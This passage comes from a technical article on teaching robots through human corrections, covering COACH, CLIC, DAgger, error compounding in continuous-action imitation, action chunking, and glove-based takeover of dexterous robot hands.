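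On a two-legged walking task, CAIR learned fast at first, but some ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms later passed it. Sheidlower and colleagues suspect this happened because the teacher approved almost everything once the robot was walking. Feedback that the learner can predict carries almost no information. None of these experiments used human teachers. CAIR also learns from the task reward, so the experiments don't show that good/bad feedback alone is enough for continuous actions.

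### Telling the agent which way to go

The other COACH, which uses relative corrections, moves the policy by a fixed amount in the direction the person indicates, so it doesn't halve the range each round as in the seven-round example. With a step of 1% of the range, getting from the middle to the edge could take 50 rounds. A step of 20% gets there in three but overshoots targets in between.

The original COACH therefore adjusts the step size. According to *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2019), the algorithm learns to predict the person's corrections from earlier ones and scales each update by the size of that prediction. If the person keeps saying "more", the prediction approaches +1 and the steps grow. If they alternate between "more" and "less", it falls towards zero and the steps shrink, much as in the halving method.

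D-COACH, the deep-learning version, replaces this predictor with a memory of past corrections and repeatedly retrains the network on them. That gets more use out of each correction, but the corrections go out of date. If the person said "further right" when the arm was not moving sideways, the stored target might be 1 mm to the right. Once the policy has learned to move 1.8 mm to the right, retraining on that target pulls it back. D-COACH limits this problem by keeping only recent corrections, but that discards information from the person's earlier feedback.

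The 2019 D-COACH experiments provide little evidence about large action spaces. The "high-dimensional" in the paper's title refers to the camera images, and none of the tasks had more than three action dimensions. One was a racing game with steering, acceleration and braking. For a small wheeled robot, the researchers replaced the two wheel speeds with forward speed and turning speed as the actions, because people found it easier to give feedback on those.

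*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration* (2019) expected corrective feedback to be more effective than evaluative feedback, especially in larger action spaces. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) later compared the two in simulation. In a billiards game where the agent chose which direction to hit the cue ball, relative corrections gave the same speed-up as good/bad ratings with a fifth as many labels. When a four-legged robot had to walk to a goal without collisions, ratings took almost ten times as many labels as relative corrections, and 350 to 500 corrections were enough to guide learning.

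In both tasks, the agent's action was a direction in a plane, which is a single angle. The labeler therefore had hardly more options than with good/bad ratings, yet "further left" gave the learner far more information than "bad" did. This supports the idea that corrections are more informative, but it doesn't show that their advantage grows with the action space. The comparison with demonstrations was mixed. The walking robot needed only 50 to 100 demonstration labels, while in billiards relative corrections worked about as well as demonstrations or slightly better. Programs supplied the labels in all of these comparisons.

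Schiavi and colleagues also found a way to take the person out of most of the rounds. They train a network to predict the correction for any state and action, and the agent applies it repeatedly to its own proposal:

$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \phi(s, a_k)$$

Here $\phi$ is the predicted correction. The agent adjusts its action, predicts the next correction, and repeats until the changes become small. Errors build up if the adjusted actions drift away from those the person labelled, so the system periodically collects new labels for the adjusted actions. *ORPA* (2026) uses learning to fill in what a short command leaves out. After a failed first attempt, the person can say "too left" or "too high", and a network turns the command into a change of action whose size depends on the robot's current situation.

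### Half-spaces, cones and balls

*From Action Labels to Sets* gives a geometric way to compare these signals. Its method, CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections), treats an action with $d$ dimensions as a point in $d$-dimensional space. For each correction, CLIC uses the robot's action $a^r$ and the action $a^h$ that the person's feedback indicates to define a set of actions that could still be right. It then trains the policy to choose from that set.

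A comparison states only that $a^h$ is better than $a^r$. If we assume that better actions are closer to the right one, the right action must be closer to $a^h$ than to $a^r$. All the points that satisfy this form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary midway between the two:

$$\{a : \|a - a^r\| \ge \|a - a^h\|\}$$

The double bars mean straight-line distance. The boundary is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. In any number of dimensions, it rules out half the directions the agent could move in.

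A relative correction narrows the candidate actions to a cone that opens in the direction the person indicated. Its tip lies at $(1-\varepsilon)a^r + \varepsilon a^h$, on the line between the two actions, and the angle $\alpha$ sets its width. CLIC assumes that moving in the person's direction is better than moving the same distance in any direction at an angle of $\alpha$ to it. Each of these assumed comparisons keeps one half-space, and the cone is the intersection of them all. The cone extends without limit because the person didn't say how far to move.

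An absolute correction keeps a ball around the person's action:

$$\{a : \|a - a^h\| \le (1-\varepsilon)\,\|a^r - a^h\|\}$$

The farther the person moves the action, the larger the ball, so small corrections to a nearly correct policy leave small balls. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 1, the ball shrinks to a single point, and the method becomes ordinary copying.

Suppose the jammed plug can move in two dimensions and the right action is 2 mm to the right and 1 mm back, or (2, 1). The robot proposes (0, 0), and the person prefers (1, 0). This rules out every sideways movement of less than 0.5 mm but still allows one of 50 mm. Three more comparisons, (1, 0) over (1, −1), (2, 0) over (3, 0) and (2, 1) over (2, 2), narrow the possible actions to a square with sides of 2 mm.

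Two relative corrections do slightly better. From (0, 0), the person points towards (2, 1), which keeps a cone 30 degrees wide. If the robot later proposes (2, 3), the person points straight forward, and the two cones overlap in a patch about 1.4 mm wide and 1.8 mm long. A single absolute correction from (0, 0) to (2.2, 1), with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.5, leaves a circle of radius 1.2 mm, even though the person was 0.2 mm off. A later correction from (2.6, 1) to (2.1, 0.9) leaves a circle of radius about 0.25 mm.

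More dimensions widen the gap between comparisons and the other signals. Enclosing a region in $d$ dimensions takes at least $d + 1$ half-spaces, so without limits on the actions, 56 dimensions need at least 57 comparisons before the set of remaining actions is bounded. A cone 30 degrees wide contains one twelfth of all directions in two dimensions, but only about one in 21,000 in seven. A correction that points in the right direction therefore carries more information as the dimensions increase, but only because the person has to get the direction right in every dimension.

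The cone's angle also has to allow for mistakes in the corrections. *From Action Labels to Sets* tested cones of different widths on a task with seven action dimensions. When corrections were accurate, the success rate fell once the cone was wider than 120 degrees, because it contained too many bad actions. When corrections were 45 degrees off, the success rate fell once the cone was narrower than 90 degrees, because it could exclude the right action.

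The paper also proves that, at a single state, the intersection of these sets eventually contains only right actions. The proof assumes that the policy keeps trying actions from the remaining set, that the person has some chance of correcting every wrong one, and that each set includes at least one right action. It doesn't establish how many corrections this takes. A robot almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so in practice CLIC never computes the intersection and relies on the network to combine corrections from similar states.

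### Testing the shapes in simulation

The main experiments cover four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (Push-T), putting a square nut on a peg (Square), moving a can to a bin (Pick-Can) and lifting an object with two arms (TwoArm-Lift). The last three come from the robosuite test tasks. A scripted policy acts as the teacher. Every second step, it corrects the learner if their actions differ by more than a set threshold. The researchers repeated every experiment three times, with 160 episodes per run, and averaged the success rates from the last eight episodes.

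The objective used for comparisons came from Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) designed for human takeovers in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*. PVP assigns a high value to the person's actions and a low value to the actions they overrode, then spreads these values to the steps where nobody intervened. It requires no reward, and it learned tasks including driving in the game Grand Theft Auto V.

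CLIC-Half is the version of CLIC that uses cones, and CLIC-Explicit is a simpler version with a Gaussian policy. These experiments use an improved variant of D-COACH that re-estimates old corrections as the policy changes.

| Task (action dimensions) | PVP, absolute corrections | CLIC-Half, absolute | CLIC-Explicit, absolute | D-COACH, relative corrections | CLIC-Half, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
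| Push-T (2) | 0.440 | 0.931 | 0.765 | 0.520 | 0.853 |
| Square (7) | 0 | 0.930 | 0.634 | 0.243 | 0.940 |
| Pick-Can (7) | 0 | 0.983 | 0.995 | 0.693 | 0.983 |
| TwoArm-Lift (14) | 0 | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.115 | 0.955 |
| Average | 0.110 | 0.954 | 0.832 | 0.393 | 0.933 |

CLIC-Half performed almost as well with relative corrections, which don't specify how far to move, as with absolute ones. The version of CLIC that uses balls averaged 0.974 with absolute corrections but failed completely with relative ones. A relative correction produces a target only a small step from the robot's action, so a ball around that target usually misses the right action. Methods that copied the targets exactly had a similar problem. A diffusion policy, a widely used type of robot policy, fell from an average of 0.960 with absolute corrections to 0.015 with relative ones.

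The relative corrections in this test were more precise than most people could give. The teacher sent the exact direction from the learner's action to its own and left out only the distance. A person who gives only +1 or −1 for each dimension treats all the necessary changes as equally large. With seven or 14 dimensions, the resulting direction is typically about 35 degrees off, while the cone in these experiments extended only 15 degrees to each side. CLIC would need a wider cone for that kind of feedback and would therefore learn less from each correction.

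In a test on a real robot, people used both absolute and relative corrections. The robot had to pour marbles from a bottle into a small bowl, using six action dimensions. The teacher gave absolute corrections for the first 16 episodes, when the policy was poor, and then switched to relative ones for small adjustments. Success rose from 60% at episode 26 to 90% by episode 41.

PVP scored zero on the tasks with seven and 14 dimensions, but the type of policy mattered at least as much as the number of dimensions. PVP and CLIC-Half both used an energy-based policy, a network that gives every action a score and makes low-scoring actions more likely. Because such a policy can represent almost any pattern of preferences, it can make $a^h$ more likely than $a^r$, as the comparison requires, and still give high probability to bad actions that nobody compared. This also happened in a small experiment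 with two action dimensions and six or seven corrections, where PVP's policy gave high probability to large areas of the action space without any data.

A Gaussian policy with a fixed width has much less freedom, because it can only make $a^h$ more likely than $a^r$ by moving its centre closer to $a^h$, which also shifts the probabilities of all other actions. CLIC-Explicit trains such a policy on pairs of actions alone. It generates many extra pairs from each correction, so it learns more from each one than it would from a plain comparison. It scored 0.932 on the task with 14 dimensions, where PVP scored zero, and did worst on Square, which has 7.

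## Why do corrections miss so many of the states an agent will reach?

A correction helps only if the agent later reaches the same state or a similar one, and the agent's own actions affect which states it reaches. Suppose a person records 30 demonstrations of the plug task, lowering the plug cleanly into the socket every time. A policy trained on those recordings drifts a millimetre to the left on its first attempt, and the plug catches on the rim. No recording shows a plug on the rim, so the policy has no example to copy, and its next action may lead to a state even less like the recorded ones. Researchers use the term distribution shift for this mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the agent reaches.

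Corrections to an earlier policy go out of date in a similar way. If a person keeps correcting a policy that misses to the left, the retrained policy may start to miss to the right, where no one has corrected it.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. The racing game that Ross and colleagues used to test DAgger has a floating track that the kart can fall off. Policies that copied only the expert's laps got no better with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., a policy trained the same way often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data never included Mario standing right next to one. Neither game has a large action space. The kart's only action is its steering, a single number between −1 and 1, and Mario has four buttons.

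### DAgger step by step

For the kart, each round of DAgger was one lap. The expert drove the first lap, which produced about 1,000 game images, each paired with the expert's steering. On each later lap, the latest policy drove and the expert gave the steering they would have chosen for each image. The learner then retrained on all the laps so far. At the end, the researchers kept the policy that did best in validation.

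After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. The 15 laps come to about 50 minutes of driving, at five steering decisions a second.

Ross and colleagues also give a guarantee. $H$ is again the number of steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. $J(\pi)$ is the total expected cost of a policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. If the copied policy picks a wrong action in a share $\epsilon$ of the states the expert visits, then plain imitation satisfies

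$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + H^2 \epsilon$$

One factor of $H$ is there because the first mistake can happen at any step, and the other because every later step may then go wrong as well. With 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, the extra cost can be as high as 25, or half the task. For DAgger, the best policy found after enough rounds satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u H \epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on the states collected over all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with $H$. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If $u$ is 2 and the error rate is again 1%, the middle term is 1 instead of 25. A jammed plug is easy to recover from, so $u$ is small. If the robot drops the plug out of reach, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and DAgger's guarantee is no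 better than plain imitation's. The number of rounds also has to grow roughly in proportion to $uH$.

Labelling data for DAgger is a lot of work. For a seven-dimensional arm, a person has to choose 350 numbers to label one 50-step episode, and has to do so without controlling the arm. Some of this work is wasted because early policies visit states that later ones never return to. In the early rounds, for example, Mario spent much of the time stuck in one place. Letting the expert control a share of the steps, halved each round, gave more varied data but raised the average distance only from 2,980 to 3,030.

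Whether live labels are worth collecting depends partly on how they are counted. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, build on an earlier result that no interactive method can beat plain imitation in general if cost is measured by the number of whole trajectories labelled. They count labelled states instead, and study a version of DAgger in which the expert labels one random state from the latest attempt in each round. This method has a better guarantee than plain imitation if a live label costs much less than $R/\mu$ times as much as one step of a demonstration, where $R$ is the most reward possible in an episode and $\mu$ limits the reward lost in recovering from one mistake. If a task is worth 50 points and a mistake loses at most five, $R/\mu$ is 10, so a live label can cost several times as much as a demonstrated step and still be better value.

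Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated robots with continuous actions. On several of them, the live version needed half as many labels to match plain imitation, though it gained less on the easier tasks. Trained programs served as the expert, so the test doesn't show how much work it takes a person to give a live label.

Gu and colleagues compared live correction with an equal amount of new demonstrations on four two-armed tasks with real robots, and live correction worked better. Their system also learned from the policy's own successful runs, so the corrections may not explain the whole advantage. In a second comparison, keeping the policy fixed while people corrected it and training only afterwards worked about as well as updating it throughout. Corrections to the earlier policy therefore had not gone badly out of date in a session of less than an hour.

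### Counting every possible sequence

If a person has to prepare the agent for every sequence of actions, covering them all seems hopeless. An agent with six actions can produce $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, different sequences in ten steps. A person who looked at one sequence per second would need almost two years to see them all. A robot with seven action dimensions and only ten settings for each has $10^7$, or ten million, possible actions at each step and $10^{70}$ possible sequences over ten steps.

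These figures greatly overstate how many labels an agent needs. A trained policy concentrates on a few actions in each state. If only two of the six actions are plausible in each state, ten steps give 1,024 sequences. Many sequences also end in the same place, since moving left and then right has much the same result as moving right and then left. Where similar states require similar actions, one label also covers the states around it. With ten steering levels, the kart had $10^{1000}$ possible sequences per lap, yet 15 labelled laps were enough.

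However, concentration helps only while the agent stays near the labelled states, and smoothness gives only approximately right actions. With continuous actions, those small errors can be a problem in themselves.

### Why approximate copying can fail

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied what a learner can achieve from demonstrations alone. The learner receives $n$ recordings of an expert, each $H$ steps long, and must learn to act without further contact with the expert or the environment. It doesn't know how the environment responds to actions.

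The problem is set up to look easy. The expert always takes the same action in the same state, and its actions change smoothly from one state to the next. The environment is stable, meaning the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially over time, both when the environment runs by itself and when the expert is in control. The learner's policy must also be smooth and depend only on the current state, and any randomness in its actions must be the same in every state. Many ordinary neural-network policies meet these conditions.

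Even so, there are tasks of this kind where the error on the expert's states is small and the error in use is exponentially larger. The error on the expert's states shrinks as $\epsilon_n = n^{-s/k}$. In use, no method that produces a simple policy can guarantee an error below a constant times

$$\min\{1.05^H \epsilon_n,\; c\}$$

where $c$ is a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. If the environment is unstable by itself, the factor becomes $2^H$, and no type of policy escapes it. That second result needs a number of state dimensions that grows with the logarithm of the task length.

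| Growth with task length | Factor at 50 steps (5 seconds) | Factor at 500 steps (50 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| $H$ | 50 | 500 |
| $H^2$ | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| $1.2^H$ (illustration) | about 9,100 | about $4 \times 10^{39}$ |
| $1.05^H$ (theorem, stable) | about 11 | about 39 billion |
| $2^H$ (theorem, unstable) | about $10^{15}$ | about $3 \times 10^{150}$ |

The times assume ten commands a second. The size of the base matters as much as the fact that the growth is exponential. With a base of 1.2, the growth at 50 steps is far beyond $H^2$. With the theorem's base of 1.05, it is a factor of about 11, which is still below $H$, and it overtakes $H^2$ only after about 220 steps. A factor of 11 can still ruin a precise task, because it turns an error of a tenth of a millimetre into one of more than a millimetre, about the size that made the connector insertions fail.

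In the formula for $\epsilon_n$, $s$ measures how smooth the expert's behaviour is, and $k$ is the number of state dimensions that the hard-to-learn part of it depends on. Halving the error takes $2^{k/s}$ times as many demonstrations. With $s = 2$, that means twice as many for two dimensions and 128 times as many for 14. Offsetting the elevenfold growth at 50 steps would take about 11 times as many demonstrations for two dimensions and 26 million times as many for 14. This requirement comes from the size of the state space, though a robot with more joints usually has more state dimensions as well.

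Discrete actions avoid the problem because a learner can match them exactly. If the expert and the learner both press "jump", no error is left to grow. The $H^2\epsilon$ bound measures error as the share of steps where the two actions differ. A learner with continuous actions may come within a hundredth of a millimetre of the expert's movement at every step and still never match it exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a curve from $n$ exact points. The typical distance from the curve can shrink to $1/n$, but the share of wrong answers stays at 100%. With $\epsilon = 1$, the bound for plain imitation allows failure at every step, so it is useless. Rounding the actions to a list makes exact matches possible again, but leaves a rounding error that can grow in the same way.

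### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses two environments that the demonstrations can't tell apart. Take a state with two numbers, a sideways error $x$ and a second quantity $z$, and an action with two numbers, $u$ and $w$. With one choice of the constants in the proof, the environments follow these rules:

$$\text{A:}\quad x' = 1.5x + 0.75z + u, \qquad z' = -0.75x + w$$

$$\text{B:}\quad x' = -0.875x + 0.75z + u, \qquad z' = w$$

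The dash marks the value at the next step. With $u$ and $w$ at zero, both environments settle. A settles only because a sideways error changes $z$, which then pushes $x$ back.

The expert knows which environment it is in and cancels every error at once. In A it uses $u = -1.5x - 0.75z$, and in B it uses $u = 0.875x - 0.75z$. But the demonstrations in this part of the state space all start with $x = 0$, and the expert keeps it there, so the recordings from A and B are identical. A learner trained on them uses $u = -0.75z$, which also cancels the push that kept A stable, and it gets no information about how to respond to $x$.

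The learner still has to choose a response to $x$. If it adds $ax$ to its action, each step multiplies the sideways error by $1.5 + a$ in A and by $a - 0.875$ in B. Choosing $a = -1.5$ eliminates the error in one step in A, but in B it makes the error 2.375 times as large at every step. The best compromise, $a = -0.3125$, makes the error grow by about 19% per step in both environments, or roughly 5,400-fold in 50 steps.

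An exact copy would never leave $x = 0$, so the full proof also needs a source of small errors. It adds a second region where the expert follows a curve that no finite number of recordings can determine exactly. The learner's slight error there moves $x$ slightly away from 0. The learner could stay safe by doing nothing, but then it would fail to imitate the expert in the states that the recordings cover.

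Live correction would solve this problem almost immediately. At any state where $x$ isn't zero, the expert's action would be $-1.5x$ or $0.875x$ (plus the known part), so a single label would show which environment the learner was in. The theorem covers only learning without further interaction, so it gives a reason to want live correction but doesn't show that it fails. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open the benefits and limits of further interaction.

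The result is also a worst-case one, so it proves that such tasks exist but not that plug insertion is one of them. It doesn't show that more action dimensions make the problem harder, since the core example needs only two. The difficulty comes from continuous actions and from the learner not knowing how the environment responds.

### Ways around the theorem

In theory, a policy can avoid the exponential growth in the stable case by dropping any of the three requirements for simplicity. A policy with memory can use the result of its first action to identify which environment it is in. A policy with the right kind of randomness can make a new guess at each step. In a simplified, one-dimensional version of the problem, one correct guess removes the error, so the chance that any error remains after ten steps is about one in a thousand, though that error would be very large. Simchowitz and colleagues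 tested more practical methods on their hard stable environment. Ordinary imitation got worse in use even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Diffusion policies, which turn random numbers into an action through several rounds of refinement, did better. Diffusion policies improved further with action chunking, where the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before using the next observation.

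Chunking can work because a policy can't react badly to its own errors while it isn't taking in new observations. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that long enough chunks stop the exponential growth if the environment is stable by itself. The error in use is then at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, however long the task. Planning several actions but carrying out only the first doesn't help. They caution that chunking depends on that stability, which robot arms typically get from a low-level controller that holds the arm to a commanded position.

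Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, checked the assumption on 12 simulated manipulation tasks. At many states, Goyal added an error of typical size to one action, replayed the rest unchanged, and measured how far the robot ended up from its original path. Over 24 steps, the error clearly shrank in at most 5.5% of the states in any test, clearly grew in 3% to 31%, and did neither in the rest. Errors that grew did so mostly in the first few steps, then levelled off. The proof assumes that errors die out, but in these tasks they rarely did, though they didn't keep growing exponentially either. Letting the policy replan after every step seldom made the error shrink. Goyal suggests training policies on disturbed states together with the actions that recover from them, the kind of data that corrections supply.

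Chunking also helps for reasons that have little to do with stability. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunking with a policy that picks actions one at a time but bases each one on an observation from several steps earlier. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, the success rate was 68.9% for ordinary single-step policies, 89.2% with chunks and 94.0% with the delay. An older observation contains less accumulated error, so it looks more like the demonstrations. In their analysis, the worst-case growth falls from $2^H$ to about $(k+1)^{H/k}$, where $k$ is now the length of the chunk or the delay. For 50 steps and $k = 10$, it falls from about $10^{15}$ to 161,000. If the actions are target positions that the robot reaches almost exactly, the growth is only about $H^2$ without chunks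 or delays, and using either divides it by $k$.

People's habits also matter. Demonstrators often pause before changing direction, for instance just after gripping a drawer handle. A policy whose only input is the current state has no information about how long the pause has lasted, but chunks and delays can reproduce it. The delay sometimes does worse than chunking, as on a precise tool-hanging task where chunks reached 75.2% and the delay 51.6%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to the chunked policy learning to predict each action from many different delays, which works like averaging several models.

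The case for diffusion policies has also changed. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow models, which are close relatives of diffusion policies, with ordinary regression on 28 benchmarks. With the same network designs, regression did about as well on nearly all the tasks. The flow models were clearly better only on a few that needed high precision, such as tool hanging, where they succeeded 78% of the time and regression 58%. Removing the randomness when the policy acts made almost no difference, so that randomness can't explain the advantage. Pan and colleagues attribute it to computing the action in several steps, with training targets for each step and some noise during training. A version with two steps and no randomness when acting did about as well as the full models.

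The third way to avoid exponential error growth is to spread out the demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain imitation avoids this growth if the expert's recordings cover the space around the usual path well enough. Zhang and colleagues get this coverage by adding noise to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out, while recording the action the expert intended, so the recordings show how the expert recovers from small disturbances. In their theory, this works even in environments that are unstable by themselves, if everything is smooth and some recordings are free of noise. On a simulated running robot, adding noise did about as well as methods that repeatedly query the expert, and on a simulated humanoid it was more reliable than DAgger.

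The strongest reason to doubt that good coverage requires someone to correct the agent live is Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that repeated queries to an expert are unnecessary in theory. But their method relies on the learner staying close enough to the expert that the disturbances that matter are small, and a reinforcement learning agent need not stay that close.

### Why exploration keeps producing new states

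An imitation learner visits unfamiliar states by accident, and usually does so less as it improves. In the kart game, later policies drove more like the expert, so each new lap contained fewer of these states. A reinforcement learning agent, however, tries unfamiliar actions on purpose, because it needs to find out whether they earn more reward.

With more action dimensions, this exploration can go further from what people have labelled. If the agent adds random noise of size $\sigma$ to each of $d$ dimensions, its action typically moves about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the original, which is 2.6σ for seven dimensions and 7.5σ for 56. How much the resulting states differ depends on the task, since some movements cancel out and others cause collisions. With less noise, the agent stays closer to familiar states but learns more slowly which changes are improvements.

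Training on reward can then make the policy visit the new states more often. Suppose the agent finds that tilting the plug sometimes gets it in faster. It will tilt more often, and after a few updates most of its attempts may begin in a position that appears in none of the demonstrations. The person's earlier corrections, which were right for an upright plug, may be wrong for a tilted one. Pursuing reward led the Road Runner agent in the same way to the corner where its Blocker failed.

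An agent with a reliable reward can learn from its own results in states that no person has seen, which a pure imitation learner can't do, so not every new state needs a human label. But the reward helps little when it stays at zero until the task is finished, as when inserting a plug, or when even one mistake in a new state is unacceptable. Someone then has to keep watching for as long as the policy keeps changing, unless the agent has learned to return to familiar states by itself.

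## Can a person correct dozens of action dimensions at once?

An operator who notices a problem in time still has to send the robot a correction. The six axes of a SpaceMouse are enough for the plug task, but robots with fingers need far more. The robot in *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 56 degrees of freedom, with seven in each of its two arms and 21 in each of its two hands.

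People can correct a robot with dozens of action dimensions while it is running, mainly by wearing gloves that measure all their finger movements at once. With gloves, the number of dimensions is less of a problem than the mismatch between the positions of the person's hand and the robot's hand when the person takes over.

### Two axes for 56 dimensions

People who can't use gloves, or don't have them, often use a two-axis joystick and switch between modes. In *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021) describe using a fork on the end of a robot arm to cut and pick up a piece of tofu. In the first mode, the joystick moves the fork sideways until it is above the tofu. The person switches to a second mode to tilt the fork for cutting and to a third to push it down. They then return to the second mode to set the fork upright and to the third to stab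 the piece, making four switches in total if nothing goes wrong.

Three modes cover the six dimensions of the fork's movement, with two dimensions per mode. At that rate, the 56-dimensional robot would need 28 modes. A SpaceMouse, which controls six dimensions at once, would still need ten.

The operator also has to deal with the dimensions they are not correcting. Suppose the robot is holding a drill and its index finger has slipped off the trigger. The operator has to bend that finger back while the other fingers keep their grip and the arm keeps the drill steady. But a joystick in "index finger" mode doesn't control the other 54 values. If they stay frozen, the arm stops in the middle of its movement, and if the policy keeps setting them, it may move the drill while the operator is still correcting the finger.

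A glove avoids the switching because it sends a value for every finger joint at every step. The operator doesn't have to choose these values one by one. In human grasps, the joints move together in a small number of patterns, according to research cited in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026). But the operator must also hold their other fingers in the right place, without a drill in their hand to rest them on.

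The arms need a separate input. Li and colleagues fixed a virtual-reality controller to the back of each glove to track the wrists, and added foot pedals to start and stop an intervention. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed a SpaceMouse, a glove and a pedal for just one arm and one 16-DoF hand.

### Why the robot's hand jumps

Operators usually control a robot hand with a glove by having it copy their own hand pose. This works for recording demonstrations, where the operator is in control from the start. In an intervention, the operator takes over partway through a task. If the robot is gripping a drill and the operator's hand is relaxed, the robot's hand is commanded to relax as soon as the operator takes over. Li and colleagues call this sudden movement a gesture jump. It can make the robot drop the object, and the operator often can't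 recover from that within the same attempt.

Their system, HandITL, avoids the jump by passing on only how the operator's hand has moved since the takeover. The simplest rule of this kind works on joint angles:

$$q_t = q_{t_0} + (g_t - g_{t_0})$$

Here $q_t$ is the robot's commanded joint angle at time $t$, $g_t$ is the angle the glove would normally command, and $t_0$ is the moment of takeover. Suppose that at takeover the robot's finger is bent by 60 degrees and the operator's by 20. Copying the operator's pose would open the robot's finger by 40 degrees at once. With the relative rule, the robot's finger stays at 60, and if the operator then bends their finger to 25, the robot's goes to 65.

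HandITL applies the idea to fingertips instead of joint angles. At every step, it searches for the robot hand pose that moves the fingertips relative to the wrist as the operator's have moved. The search also accounts for the distance between the thumb and the other fingers, so that the robot pinches when the operator does. It also keeps the fingers from colliding and discourages sudden changes.

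For the arms, the system turns the operator's wrist movement into a small extra velocity and adds it to the policy's command. This addition fades when the hand stops moving, so the operator doesn't have to return to a neutral position. In what Li and colleagues call copilot mode, the policy remains the main controller and the person makes small adjustments, whereas in full takeover the person's commands dominate. Copilot mode comes closest to letting a person correct one part of a movement without having to control the rest.

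### What the relative mapping achieved

Li and colleagues tested the handover on two tasks, one with a drill and one with a bread clip. In each trial, the operator grasped the object firmly, let the robot run by itself and then took over three times. Two operators shared ten trials for each method and task, which gave 30 takeovers. A second test measured how well people could work once they were in control. For each method and task, two operators ran five trials each.

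| Measure | Copying the operator's pose | Relative joint angles | HandITL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average jump in the hand command, bread clip | 0.0438 | 0.00623 | 0.000068 |
| Time to pick up and place small parts | 52.9 s | 56.7 s | 42.8 s |
| Failed grasps over ten trials, small parts | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Time to pick up the drill | 15.5 s | 17.3 s | 14.4 s |
| Trials in which the robot pressed the drill's trigger | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

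HandITL reduced the jump with the bread clip by 99.8% and the jump with the drill by 99.0%, from 0.0275 to 0.000265. Even the drill's smaller original jump was enough to make the robot release the trigger or drop the tool. With HandITL, the robot kept its grasp through nearly every takeover.

The evidence on speed and grasping is thinner. The reported 87.5% drop in grasp failures is a drop from eight to one, and the 19.1% reduction in time is from 52.9 to 42.8 seconds. Most of that reduction came from the slower operator, who went from 61.9 to 45.6 seconds, while the faster one went from 43.9 to 40.0. Copying the pose worked better for finding the drill's trigger. With the relative mapping, the robot's fingers no longer matched the operator's exactly, and without any sense of touch the operators sometimes needed a moment to find it.

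Finally, Li and colleagues tested whether corrections collected this way improve a policy. The policy was a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. They first trained it on 20 hours of demonstrations of three long tasks: taking an assembly apart with an electric drill, taking one apart by hand, and sorting small parts. They then added another hour of data, either new demonstrations or recordings of the policy running while people stepped in to correct it.

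The policies trained with interventions scored 19% better on average than those trained with standard demonstration data. The score gives partial credit for each stage of a task, and each model's average comes from ten attempts. Copilot data generally worked better than full takeovers, which Li and colleagues attribute to the recorded movements staying closer to what the policy does by itself. The study compared both kinds of data with ordinary demonstrations, not with corrections collected when the robot's hand jumps at handover. The 19% gain therefore supports live correction on a robot with 56 degrees of freedom, but it doesn't measure how much the smoother handover contributed.

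### Other ways to hand over control

Zhu and colleagues, whose robot has 54 degrees of freedom, point to another effect of mismatched hands. Even if nothing falls, the recording begins with the robot's fingers moving to match the operator's, and a policy trained on it may learn this realignment as part of the recovery.

The system still copies the operator's pose, so a command means the same thing in demonstrations, corrections and the policy's own output. When the operator intervenes, the robot returns to a position stored before the failure. A display shows both hands so that the operator can match the robot's pose, and the system then blends from the old command to the new one over two seconds. This makes the correction clean but slower to start, so a person can't use it to catch something that is already falling.

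The robot in *DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a single arm and hand. The operator wears a glove and holds a small cube that a camera tracks. When the operator presses a key, the system stores the positions of the cube and the arm, and the arm then follows only the cube's movement from there. Han and colleagues describe this step only for the arm, while the fingers follow the glove through a learned mapping. When one network learned all five fingers together, the robot's grasps collapsed into pinches between thumb and fingertip, and it could no longer wrap its hand around an object, so they trained the four fingers first and then added the thumb.

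After three rounds of corrections, the policy pulled a tissue from its pack in 19 of 20 trials and lifted a plush toy in 13 of 20. With an equal number of extra demonstrations instead, it succeeded 15 and 7 times. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself at the 5% level, but both favor corrections. The corrections also needed extra weight in training. When the learner weighted them like other data, the policy did about as well on the tissue as with extra demonstrations (16 successes) and worse on the toy (4).

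Han and colleagues report 13 minutes of human labour with corrections and 20 without. A correction took about three seconds and a demonstration about ten. At those rates, 60 initial demonstrations and 60 corrections take 13 minutes, so the figure leaves out the time the operator spent watching the robot and waiting to intervene.

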